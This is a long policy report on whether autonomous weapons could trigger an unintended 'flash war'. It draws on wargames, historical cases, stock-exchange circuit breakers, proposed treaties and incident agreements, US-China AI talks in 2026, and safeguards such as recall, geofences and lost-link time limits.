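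RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. The moves in the table are better evidence of surprise than of speed. The one-ship blockade baffled the Americans because they could not see the AI's aim, and they had time to puzzle over it. None of the moves is a rapid exchange of fire between machines, and the Japanese and American side chose to sink the submarine because it judged China's behaviour unacceptable. The game looks more like the American misjudgement of China in Korea in 1950 than like the flash crash.

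RAND also thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines made up most of the forces at the front, and most likely when those roles were reversed. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, and China to the more dangerous one. But their caution put the United States and Japan at a disadvantage, because China could decide when to escalate and they could only respond.

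This conclusion is plausible, but one game can't establish it. The Chinese side relied more on AI and also had more people in danger, so nobody can tell which mattered more. China also began the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region, and a side with that aim might have escalated whatever weapons it had.

RAND's findings also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, but that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment. The second is more hopeful than Leys's scenario, in which South Korea loses confidence in American protection when robots replace soldiers.

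### A misfire near Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a larger wargame about what happens after an autonomous weapon kills people by mistake. They recruited 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and put them in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional 2026 crisis. China's maritime militia, civilian boats that work for the state, was crowding an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. The ships had a new AI defence system that could fire by itself or wait for a person's approval. Full autonomy made it 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat.

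The teams first recommended rules for opening fire. Some read that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others read 95 to 99 per cent. The researchers also varied how well the crew had trained with the system. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the recommendations.

That result is worrying if it reflects how officials would really decide. If the system assessed 300 boats and aircraft over a few days, the less accurate version would get 45 to 90 of them wrong and the more accurate one 3 to 15. But the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose half of all teams would allow automatic fire with the accurate system and only 30 per cent with the inaccurate one. Comparing 24 teams with 24 others would detect that difference only about three times in ten.

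In the second part of the game, the president switched on the system regardless of the team's advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, an American destroyer in the network fired on militia boats and caused heavy Chinese casualties. The researchers told every team that the weapon had not worked as intended. Some teams then read that China was calling for calm and that its boats had withdrawn. Others read that Xi Jinping had said in secret that the time was right to take Taiwan, and that China was moving to control the island's airspace.

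China's behaviour did affect how the teams responded. This suggests, as sceptics would expect, that an accident's consequences depend heavily on what the two governments already want.

Lamparth and colleagues also classed the available actions as aggressive or de-escalatory. Teams that had chosen aggressive actions before the accident had a 94 per cent chance of choosing some afterwards, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had chosen de-escalatory ones. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the aggressive category included defending, gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. A team could therefore count as aggressive without attacking anyone.

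The game has a more serious limitation as a test of the fourth step. Every team played the country whose weapon had misfired, while China, which had lost people, followed a script. Whether such an accident leads to war depends first on how the country that lost people responds.

Other games have covered different parts of the problem. In early 2023, CSIS ran its crisis games as a randomised trial that varied what players knew about how far a rival power had adopted AI. The players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Their players fought small battles between American and Russian forces. Such battles can show how well the vehicles fight, but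 not whether using them would lead two governments at peace into war. Language models have also played crisis games, including one about a border dispute that League and Dawson (2026) describe in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Those games are evidence about the advice a model might give, not about how weapons would behave.

### What a wargame can prove

War on the Rocks distinguishes exploratory games, which examine a new problem, from games that researchers play many times to draw inferences. RAND's game was exploratory. It could reveal a route to war that its designers had not considered. Schelling valued games for this reason, because even the cleverest person can't list things that haven't occurred to them.

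An exploratory game can't measure how likely that route is. Even if only one in ten games like RAND's ended with a missile attack on a fleet, a team that played once might get that result, and it would probably attract more attention than a crisis resolved by telephone.

The stakes are also unreal, although it is unclear whether this makes players more or less willing to escalate. They may escalate because nobody will die and they want to see what happens. But the political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American Cold War wargames and found that senior players were generally reluctant to use even imaginary nuclear weapons.

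Much of the escalation in a wargame can come from its rules, because the designers or players have to decide how each side's machines react. If they assume that a machine returns more force than it receives, they have assumed much of what they are trying to test. In the game by Lamparth and colleagues, the misfire was certain to happen. The president's instructions also ranked avoiding escalation third, after protecting American lives and limiting damage to the ships.

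A better test would run the same crisis many times, with people playing both governments. Their patrol boats would return fire automatically in half of the games and wait for approval in the other half. The organisers would set the chance of a malfunction in advance and leave the rest to the players. If automatic fire raised the chance of war from 10 to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 120 games to have a good chance of detecting the change. With five players on each side, that would take some 1,200 people, nearly six times as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited.

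### Has a war ever begun by accident?

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey rejected the idea of accidental war in *The Causes of War* (1973). He argued that leaders intend their wars, but don't intend them to be so long and bloody, or to lose them. Evan Luard, a British scholar and former minister, surveyed wars since 1400 in *War in International Society* (1986) and could not identify one that began without at least one side intending it.

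The usual counterexample is the First World War. In a familiar account, the armies' railway timetables forced governments into a war they could no longer stop. The American historian Marc Trachtenberg disagreed, arguing that the leaders who ordered mobilisation in July 1914 understood that it would probably mean war. Tsar Nicholas II was able to cancel a general mobilisation after approving it. He did so on the evening of 29 July, after a telegram from the German emperor, and then ordered it again the next day.

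The fear that governments will attack because they expect to be attacked also has little historical support. The political scientist Dan Reiter found in 1995 that only three wars since 1816 had been pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's war with its neighbours in 1967. In his 2025 book *Untied Hands*, he argues that governments work hard to keep the freedom to stay out of wars they do not want. If he is right, they should be wary of any system that could commit them to such a war.

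This evidence counts strongly against the idea that a malfunction would lead straight to war, but less against the flash-war argument, because of how Luard defined an accident. Suppose two fleets of machines fight on Monday without orders, and on Tuesday one government decides to bomb the other's naval bases. The war would be deliberate by Luard's test, since somebody intended it when it began. The fourth step requires only that the clash leads a government to choose a war it would otherwise have avoided.

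Some wars have followed a clash that neither government ordered. On the night of 7 July 1937, Japanese troops on exercise near the Marco Polo Bridge, outside Beijing, heard shots and found that one of their men was missing. He soon returned, but fighting broke out, and historians still disagree about who fired first. Local commanders agreed a truce within days, but both governments sent more troops, and by the end of the month China and Japan were fighting a full-scale war that lasted until 1945.

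Another incident might have started the war a few months later anyway, because Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and had been pushing into northern China ever since. Even so, the case shows that a local truce may not be enough once governments have begun to treat a clash as a test of strength.

Blainey's own theory also allows for this. He thought wars usually begin when two countries disagree about which is stronger, so that both expect to gain more by fighting than by negotiating. A clash between machines could settle such a disagreement, because the navy that lost 40 boats while sinking two would learn that it was weaker. It could also make the disagreement worse. If the losing navy's engineers found a software fault and fixed it overnight, its admirals might expect to win a second battle, while their opponents took the first as proof that they were stronger.

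The historical record is also too small to rule out rare causes. The Correlates of War project, a standard academic database, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Even if none of them began by accident, the true share of accidental wars could be as high as 3 per cent. More importantly, those armies could not open fire unless people went along with it, so the absence of accidental wars is evidence about armed forces in which somebody at almost every level could hesitate. Autonomous patrols would remove that hesitation at the lowest level, although ministers deciding whether to go to war could still hesitate, as the tsar did.

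### Armed forces like to be in control

Horowitz expects commanders to insist on weapons that work and that they can control, whereas many fears about automation assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. He cites the American B-21 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons. In 2016, while the Air Force was developing it, the general in charge of the bomber force said he liked having a "man in the loop". Horowitz adds that tired, angry and badly trained people also make deadly mistakes, so some automation could reduce accidents.

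Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties in American military operations, made a related case in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), a report for the research organisation CNA. He found that common fears about AI in war did not match how armed forces operate. Before a weapon is ready to fire, people choose its mission, decide where it may go, write the rules of engagement and plan how to avoid hitting friendly forces and civilians. They may therefore have controlled most of what made a shot possible, even if they do not approve the shot itself.

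This argument makes a careless, worldwide switch to autonomous weapons unlikely, and it explains why navies have so far used automatic fire mainly to stop incoming missiles. But militaries that want control don't always have it. In 2003 the American army's own standby rule helped to cause the second Patriot shootdown.

Each navy's planning also covers only its own weapons, so two navies could both do everything Lewis would ask and still send incompatible weapons into the same strait.

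Commanders also want to win, and those who believe that speed brings victory have a reason to give up some control. The sceptics' point is therefore strongest in peacetime, and for weapons so destructive that a single mistake would be worse than losing a battle.

### After the first clash

Missiles take time to arrive, and machines soon run out of ammunition. Even an American destroyer, with 90 or more missile tubes, normally has to return to port to refill them. A battle that began at machine speed would soon slow to the pace of resupply, and people would then have to decide whether to continue.

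This is a convincing reason to think that autonomous weapons could not fight an entire war before anyone noticed. But a short battle could still cause a long war, since one salvo can sink a ship and kill 300 people. The delay for resupply helps only if leaders use it to calm things down rather than to prepare a larger attack.

Leaders often calm a crisis down. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed border in the Himalayas. Twenty Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died. Both governments sent reinforcements, but they negotiated and did not go to war. If two nuclear powers can stop after a fight that killed people, they should find it easier to stop after one that destroyed only machines.

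A clash can change what leaders believe about the other side. Suppose ministers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is planning an attack. Then the rival's boats suddenly sink ten of theirs. If ministers think such a sinking is ten times as likely when an attack is coming as when it is not, they should raise their estimate to about 53 per cent. If they know that such boats often malfunction, they may think the sinking is only three times as likely, which would raise the estimate to 25 per cent. A government that would strike first only if it thought an attack more likely than not would strike at 53 per cent but wait at 25 per cent.

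Ministers are therefore more likely to make a dangerous choice if they overestimate how reliable the rival's machines are. A government that has seen its own boats fail in tests may more readily believe that a rival's have failed too. But secrecy about accidents makes every navy's weapons look more reliable to outsiders than they are.

The number of deaths probably matters even more. In both RAND's game and Lin-Greenberg's, people tolerated the loss of machines much more readily than the loss of crews. On this evidence, a clash that sank only uncrewed boats would be unlikely to lead to war by itself. The fourth step is much more plausible if the clash also hits a crewed ship, or if it happens during a crisis in which one government already expects an attack. Navies make a hit on a crewed ship more likely when they let uncrewed boats escort crewed warships.

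### When both sides could be right

The disagreement between alarmed writers and sceptics may partly reflect different assumptions about how mature the technology is. In his 2026 article, Horowitz describes three stages in the use of a new technology:

- Automation bias: people think the technology works better than it does, and trust it when they should not.
- Trust gap: the technology has improved, but earlier disappointments or accidents make people trust it too little.
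- Calibration: with more knowledge and experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

He illustrates the second stage with the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew. In a more recent survey, soldiers who call for air support preferred aircraft with pilots, even over drones with identical capabilities.

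On this view, people who fear machine-speed escalation are mostly describing the first stage, while sceptics assume that armed forces will behave as they would in the later stages. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. Slower progress could reduce that danger because commanders would not deploy the system, and faster progress could reduce it by fixing the faults. In the second stage, officers who distrust good software may ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm, though a little distrust can still help guard against automation bias.

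The three stages help organise the debate, but they come with no estimate of how long each one lasts. The Patriot had been in service for almost two decades when it shot down the Tornado, an accident Horowitz treats as automation bias. Crews had not learned how far to trust it through years of use alone. Horowitz puts much of the emphasis on training and knowledge, which fits the case better. But autonomous weapons may be especially hard to learn about, because real encounters with an enemy's machines are rare and frequent software updates could change how the weapons behave just as a crew has learned to judge them.

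Horowitz makes a more specific prediction about nuclear forces, that governments sure they could retaliate will take fewer risks with AI. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than the United States. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, offers some support for this. It describes a wargame with 580 players. When players had reason to think that cyberattacks could disable their nuclear command system, they did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but the vulnerability did encourage them to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate.

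Evidence against Horowitz would include a country with well-hidden missile submarines letting software decide whether an attack was under way, or launch in response. It would also include the most vulnerable nuclear powers keeping people in charge for decades while more secure ones automated. If four of the nine nuclear-armed states automated at random, the chance that they would be the four least confident in their ability to retaliate would be 1 in 126, so even such a small group could provide good evidence for or against him.

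Researchers would have to rank the nine states' confidence before learning which of them had automated. Otherwise they could explain away any result by saying that a government that automated must secretly have felt insecure. Russia, for example, has thousands of nuclear warheads and missile submarines to carry some of them, yet it has announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are inferior to America's, which may be right but adds a second cause to the theory. He also expects autocrats to favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers, so if North Korea automated, it would be hard to tell whether fear of an American attack or of a coup was responsible.

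China may offer a better test, because its form of government has stayed the same while its nuclear arsenal has grown. If Horowitz is right, China should become more cautious about automation as it becomes more confident that it could retaliate. The Pentagon has reported that China is working towards being able to launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land. That capability would not contradict Horowitz, because people could still decide whether to launch, but they would have much less time and therefore a reason to rely on software.

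Confidence in nuclear retaliation may also have the opposite effect on smaller clashes. If both sides are sure that neither would start a nuclear war, each may feel safer taking risks below that level, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox. Horowitz's prediction could then be right about missiles but misleading about patrol boats. One sign of this would be that the most secure nuclear powers were also the first to let their boats return fire automatically.

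## Pauses and circuit breakers between adversaries

A circuit breaker is a rule, fixed in advance, that halts or limits automated action when some measure crosses a threshold. Its designers must decide what it measures, where the threshold lies, what stops, for how long, and who enforces the stop. Stock exchanges have tried several designs since 2010, and their experience shows what two rival navies would have to agree on.

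### Trading halts since the flash crash

The exchange's five-second halt on 6 May 2010 covered a single futures contract. American share markets already had a market-wide circuit breaker, introduced after the crash of October 1987. It required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell slightly less than that in the flash crash. In June 2010 regulators added five-minute halts for single shares. In 2013 they replaced these with price bands and tightened the market-wide rule.

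| | Single shares | The whole share market |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | A share's price against its average over the previous five minutes | The S&P 500 index against the previous day's close |
| Threshold | 5 per cent either way for large companies, 10 per cent for most others | Falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent |
| What stops | Trades outside the band, then all trading in the share if it stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds | All share trading |
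| How long | At least 5 minutes | 15 minutes at each of the first two levels, the rest of the day at the third |
| Who enforces it | The exchange that lists the share, with the others bound to follow | All the exchanges, under rules the SEC approved |

The bands are wider for very cheap shares, and the first two market-wide halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. The bands can miss a slow fall because they move with the price. A share that lost 3 per cent every five minutes would halve in under two hours without leaving its band. The market-wide rule measures from a fixed point, so a slow fall triggers it just as a fast one does.

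On 24 August 2015 the single-share rule made some prices worse. The S&P 500 fell about 5 per cent soon after the opening, too little for a market-wide halt, but the single-share rule halted 471 shares and funds 1,278 times. Most of the halts hit exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they could not while either the fund or some of its shares had stopped trading. Some funds fell by a third or more, although the shares they held fell far less.

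The market-wide rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Each time, a 7 per cent fall triggered the halt, and trading resumed after 15 minutes. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, but they did not stop prices from falling. On 16 March the index closed 12 per cent down, despite a halt in the first seconds of trading, because investors had good reason to expect a recession.

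China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. On 7 January it reached the second threshold within a couple of minutes of restarting and closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The regulator suspended the rule that night and blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a market to close rush to sell first and so cause the closure. With only two percentage points between the thresholds, anyone who hesitated after the restart risked being unable to sell until the next day. The American thresholds are six points apart, and large falls are rarer there.

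### A breaker built by treaty

*Preventing a flash war*, a paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law by the army officer Kyle Brown, the mathematician Julian Gould and the military ethicist Jesse Hamilton, proposes a similar device for war. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric" that combined factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to have a breaker tied to that metric. If the fighting escalated too fast, the breaker would pause or scale back attacks by autonomous weapons and by the software that advises commanders. Surveillance would continue so that people could see what was happening while they decided what to do.

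The proposal leaves the threshold and the length of the pause open, and both are hard to choose. In the earlier example of two boats whose exchange of fire grew by 8 per cent every two seconds, a breaker set to trip when the fire had doubled would act after 18 seconds, and one set at ten times the original fire would act after a minute. The lower threshold would limit the damage but would also trip in many small incidents that would have ended anyway. The suggested measures of escalation may be too slow for either threshold, since two fleets can exchange a great deal of fire before anyone opens a second front.

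Brown and his co-authors recognise that there would be no exchange to run the breaker, so each navy would have to calculate the metric from its own sensors. If the threshold were ten boats under attack and one side counted eleven while the other counted nine, the first would stop and the second would keep shooting. The treaty could require both sides to stop when either side's count reached the threshold, but then a losing side could declare a pause whenever it needed one.

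An attacker that knows the threshold can also stay just below it. If losing ten boats in an hour trips the breaker, a rival can sink nine an hour and destroy 72 in eight hours. Using two limits, as the exchanges do, would help, with one covering the past few minutes and the other counted from a fixed date. But near either limit, both navies would have the same motive as the Chinese investors, because a captain who expects to be forbidden to fire a minute from now has a reason to fire everything immediately.

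A pause may let the side that fires first keep what it has gained. Suppose two fleets have 40 boats each, and one sinks 15 of the other's in a single salvo that trips the breaker. In the simplest model of a gun battle, in which each fleet loses boats in proportion to the number of enemies still firing, a fleet of 40 destroys a fleet of 25 and has 31 boats left. If fighting resumed after the pause, the smaller fleet would probably lose. Brown and his co-authors suggest letting defenders respond proportionally, and they accept that a defender may suffer short-term defeats to prevent a larger war. But after a malfunction, both fleets may believe they are defending themselves. A strictly proportional reply also has a response ratio of one, which keeps an exchange going at the same level instead of ending it.

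Proponents of a circuit-breaker treaty cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. But a destroyed shell can't be used again, whereas a navy could install the breaker for an inspection and remove it the next day. Cheating would also bring the greatest advantage when the breaker tripped, because the rival's weapons would have just stopped firing. If the treaty covered only AI, crewed ships could keep firing at autonomous boats that had stopped, even if both sides complied.

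Brown and his co-authors want the Pentagon to simulate circuit breakers before anyone negotiates over them. Simulations would be cheap and could show whether any threshold stops runaway exchanges without rewarding a surprise attack, but they would not provide a neutral party to enforce a pause.

### Who stops first

Even without a treaty, two governments might both want their machines to stop. Suppose each can order a ten-minute pause without knowing whether the other will do the same. The numbers below are invented and show each side's losses.

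| | B pauses | B keeps firing |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A loses 2, B loses 2 | A loses 20, B loses 1 |
| A keeps firing | A loses 1, B loses 20 | A loses 8, B loses 8 |

Both sides would rather pause and lose 2 each than keep firing and lose 8 each. But if B keeps firing, A loses 20 by pausing and only 8 by firing back, so A won't stop without some assurance that B will too. With these numbers, a promise alone isn't enough, because A loses slightly less by firing at a rival that has stopped. The operators of the two cyber defences faced the same prisoner's dilemma. A needs to know that B will resume firing if A does.

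Each side could instead pause for one minute and renew the pause only if the other has also stopped. If A pauses alone, it then suffers only about a tenth as much extra damage as before, for a total loss of 9.2 instead of 20. If A fires while B is paused, it gains little, because B resumes firing a minute later, and A loses about 7.3. If both pause and keep renewing, each still loses only 2. A is now better off trying a pause if it thinks the chance that B will join in is above about 18 per cent, and once both have stopped, neither gains by starting again.

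The number of renewals must not be fixed in advance, because a known final minute would undermine the truce, just as a fixed end undermined peace in the AI agents' crisis game.

A pause must also last longer than the flight time of weapons already in the air, or each side will take the other's last missiles for a breach. But if a rival could sink the whole fleet in that time, even the shortest useful pause would risk losing the fleet. Short pauses are therefore most promising between small groups of boats that can do each other only limited damage, and least promising between swarms that can destroy each other in one volley.

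### Rules for encounters

Governments can also lower the risk through confidence-building measures, which don't require changes to the weapons themselves. Horowitz follows the political scientist Marie-France Desjardins in sorting these measures into four kinds: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting readiness or activity.

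Hotlines are the most familiar of these measures. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to pass between them during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were going to the ship's aid. Leaders could not use a hotline to halt an exchange of fire that lasts a minute, but it could help ministers decide the next day whether the other side intended the attack.

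A hotline helps only if somebody uses it. India and Pakistan had a military hotline in March 2022, yet India took two days to explain a missile it had accidentally fired into Pakistan. In August 2022 China suspended maritime safety talks with the United States in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker. The talks did not resume until 2024. Beijing treats contact as a favour it can withdraw, so it may close a channel just when a crisis makes it useful.

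The model for rules of the road is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships had spent years shadowing, crowding and sometimes hitting each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep well clear of the other side's ships, to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at them. It also required several days' notice of activities that could endanger shipping. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

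The agreement did not limit the number of ships or set a minimum distance. Serious incidents became less common, and most of the annual meetings went ahead even when relations were bad. But the agreement could not stop a government that wanted a collision. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships sailing through waters that Moscow claimed off Crimea. Horowitz judges that the agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

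In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It was one item on a list that ran from the easy to the ambitious:

- Talks between academics and between armed forces, and shared norms or a code of conduct.
- Openness about how each country tests military AI, and common testing standards.
- An agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.
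- Markings that show when a vehicle is autonomous.
- Areas that autonomous weapons may not enter.
- Human control over nuclear launches, and no nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

Autonomous boats could show distinctive lights, just as ships that cannot manoeuvre already show two red lights, one above the other. Captains would then know not to expect a sailor's judgement from a marked boat. But rivals would also know which boats they could harass or capture without risking anybody's life, and an owner could switch a boat from remote control to autonomy without changing its lights.

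An incidents agreement can avoid that problem by regulating what a boat does instead of what controls it. Anyone with radar can check whether a boat came within a kilometre of a warship, and nobody has to disclose software. The agreement could also require the owner to keep an operator on a published radio channel. In the earlier example of a boat on a collision course, the warship's captain had less than six minutes, while a call between headquarters took at least fifteen. An operator who answered within one minute could admit the fault and perhaps stop the boat.

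Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He also warns that what one side reveals about making AI safe may help the other make better weapons. He would start by sharing knowledge that improves safety without improving performance, comparable to the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But nobody has yet worked out what the AI equivalent would be.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

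The broadest commitment is the Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023, which sixty countries have endorsed. Under it, they should test military AI and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It isn't binding, and China and Russia did not endorse it at the launch.

China and the United States held their first official bilateral talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, and the talks went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless reached an accord in Peru that November. The newspaper describes it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the White House's statement was narrower, affirming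 human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording leaves both countries free to use AI in the systems that warn of an attack, and those warnings could largely determine what a leader decides.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they could not agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council calling it AI. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

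Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to cover civilian systems that go wrong, such as an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, so it may have little to do with patrol boats. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. A military version would face the same problems, and they would be harder to solve because navies are more secretive than companies and reports might have to arrive within minutes.

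Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's news agency quoted Xi as wanting AI to remain "under human control". The passage, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), does not mention weapons. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A joint declaration that day by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but left AI out (Xinhua,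 *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

Bessent's wording, taken literally, would not prevent a flash war. A boat that returns fire in a strait is not a "major military operation", so the understanding does not cover the first of the five steps. It would matter at the fourth step if it kept people in charge of whatever followed the first clash, but both governments say they already intend that. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Officials could start with a scenario of two armed boats in a strait, and work out who would call whom, on what line, and what each boat would do until somebody answered. Trump and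 Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

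## Recall, abort and limits on where machines may fire

A government can limit its own weapons without waiting for a rival to agree. It can build in ways to stop them, and it can restrict where and when they may fire. These limits can't prevent a rival's boat from firing by mistake, but they make it less likely that the government's own boats will start an exchange or keep one going.

### Ways to stop a weapon

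| Safeguard | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or abort: an operator orders the weapon home or cancels an attack | A working link and an operator who notices in time | Jamming, or harm that happens too quickly |
| Geofence: software blocks fire outside a set area | Accurate position data | Spoofing, in which an enemy sends false navigation signals |
| Time limit: the weapon stops attacking after a set period | A limit short enough for the weapon's speed | The weapon travels too far before time runs out |
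| Self-neutralisation: the weapon disarms, sinks or destroys itself | A mechanism that almost always works | A few weapons stay live |
| Ammunition limit: the weapon fires a set number of shots without a new order | A cap that other software can't override | Decoys use up the shots, or many weapons each use their full allowance |

Recall is the most flexible of these, because an operator can respond to something nobody planned for, but the order has to arrive before the harm is done. In mid-2025 a US Navy drone boat under tow off California accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain, who was rescued, into the water. Nobody was jamming the drone boat, and people were close by, but they had no time to stop it. DefenseScoop first reported the accident, and Reuters later attributed both it and a collision between two drone boats to a mix of software failures and human error.

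A device that kept the engine off during towing might have prevented the accident without anyone having to react. Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault leaves the machine in its safest state. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. A weapon's trigger could likewise stay locked except while it receives a valid signal.

A geofence can fail without anyone noticing. In June 2017, satellite navigation showed at least 20 ships in the Black Sea as being at an airport, though one was more than 30 kilometres from it. With an error that large, a drone could be well inside a neighbouring country while its software showed it in its own territory. Inertial navigation tracks a vehicle's own movements and needs no outside signal, but a good system drifts by about two kilometres an hour, and a cheap one drifts much more. A drone could hold fire whenever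 its satellite and inertial positions differed by more than the expected drift. An enemy could still shift the false satellite position slowly enough to avoid an obvious jump, so the fence needs a wide margin.

Self-neutralisation works best with a backup. International rules adopted in 1996 for scattered anti-personnel mines allow up to 10 per cent to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. They also require a second feature, such as a battery that runs flat without needing a command or a communications link, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If 10 per cent of mines fail to destroy themselves and the two features fail independently, the backup has to work 99 times in 100.

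An ammunition limit also works without a communications link or a position fix, but it applies to each weapon separately, so a hundred boats allowed ten shots each can fire a thousand.

### How far a lost drone can stray

A time limit also limits how far a weapon can travel. A drone that flies at 50 metres a second with a 30-minute limit can travel 90 kilometres. If a border is 20 kilometres away, the limit must be under six minutes and 40 seconds to keep the drone from crossing it.

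Even that figure is too generous in some conditions:

- With a tailwind of 10 metres a second, the drone reaches the border in 333 seconds.
- If the drone carries a missile with a range of five kilometres, it can hit the other side after 300 seconds.
- If the drone switches off its engine a kilometre up and glides ten metres for every metre it falls, it travels another 10 kilometres, so the limit has to be under 200 seconds.

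Starting the clock at the last valid contact with the operator is better than starting it at launch, which would leave the drone little time to patrol. If the operator's equipment sends a coded signal every few seconds, and each signal resets the clock to 300 seconds, the drone can patrol for as long as the link and its fuel last. Once the link fails, it can travel no more than 15 kilometres in still air.

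Approval to attack can also go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 40 kilometres an hour, each could be anywhere within 13 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 560 square kilometres. If the swarm searches that whole area, approval to attack one formation becomes permission to attack any tank it finds.

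Governments accepted the principle behind such limits more than a century ago. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking ships after the fighting had ended. The Hague Convention on submarine mines, signed in 1907, therefore set three rules:

- A drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour of its user losing control of it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
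- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

The one-hour limit on drifting mines runs from the moment control ends, as a lost-link timer does. An hour is far too long for a drone, because the drone in the example would cover 180 kilometres in that time, while a mine drifting at one metre a second would move only 3.6. A modern version would have to set a maximum distance, with the time limit calculated from the weapon's speed.

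The Hague rules also depended on mechanisms that nobody could check once a mine was in the water. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Turkish and Romanian naval teams dealt with mines drifting in the Black Sea. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for them.

### When the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do if it loses contact. It can hold fire, return to base or continue its mission.

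Holding fire when a boat loses contact is the safest choice for avoiding escalation, but it lets an enemy jam the boat and then capture or sink it. If boats return to base instead, an enemy can clear a disputed area without firing a shot. If they carry on, jamming no longer protects the enemy, but the owner can't call them off. In Leys's scenario about American submersibles, the ceasefire collapsed because the submersibles couldn't be called off without a communications link.

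Weapons that keep operating after losing contact with their operators differ in what they can do without human approval. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a target that a person had already selected. Russia's V2U can reportedly find, choose and attack its own targets where jamming blocks radio control, so it can begin an attack that nobody has specifically approved.

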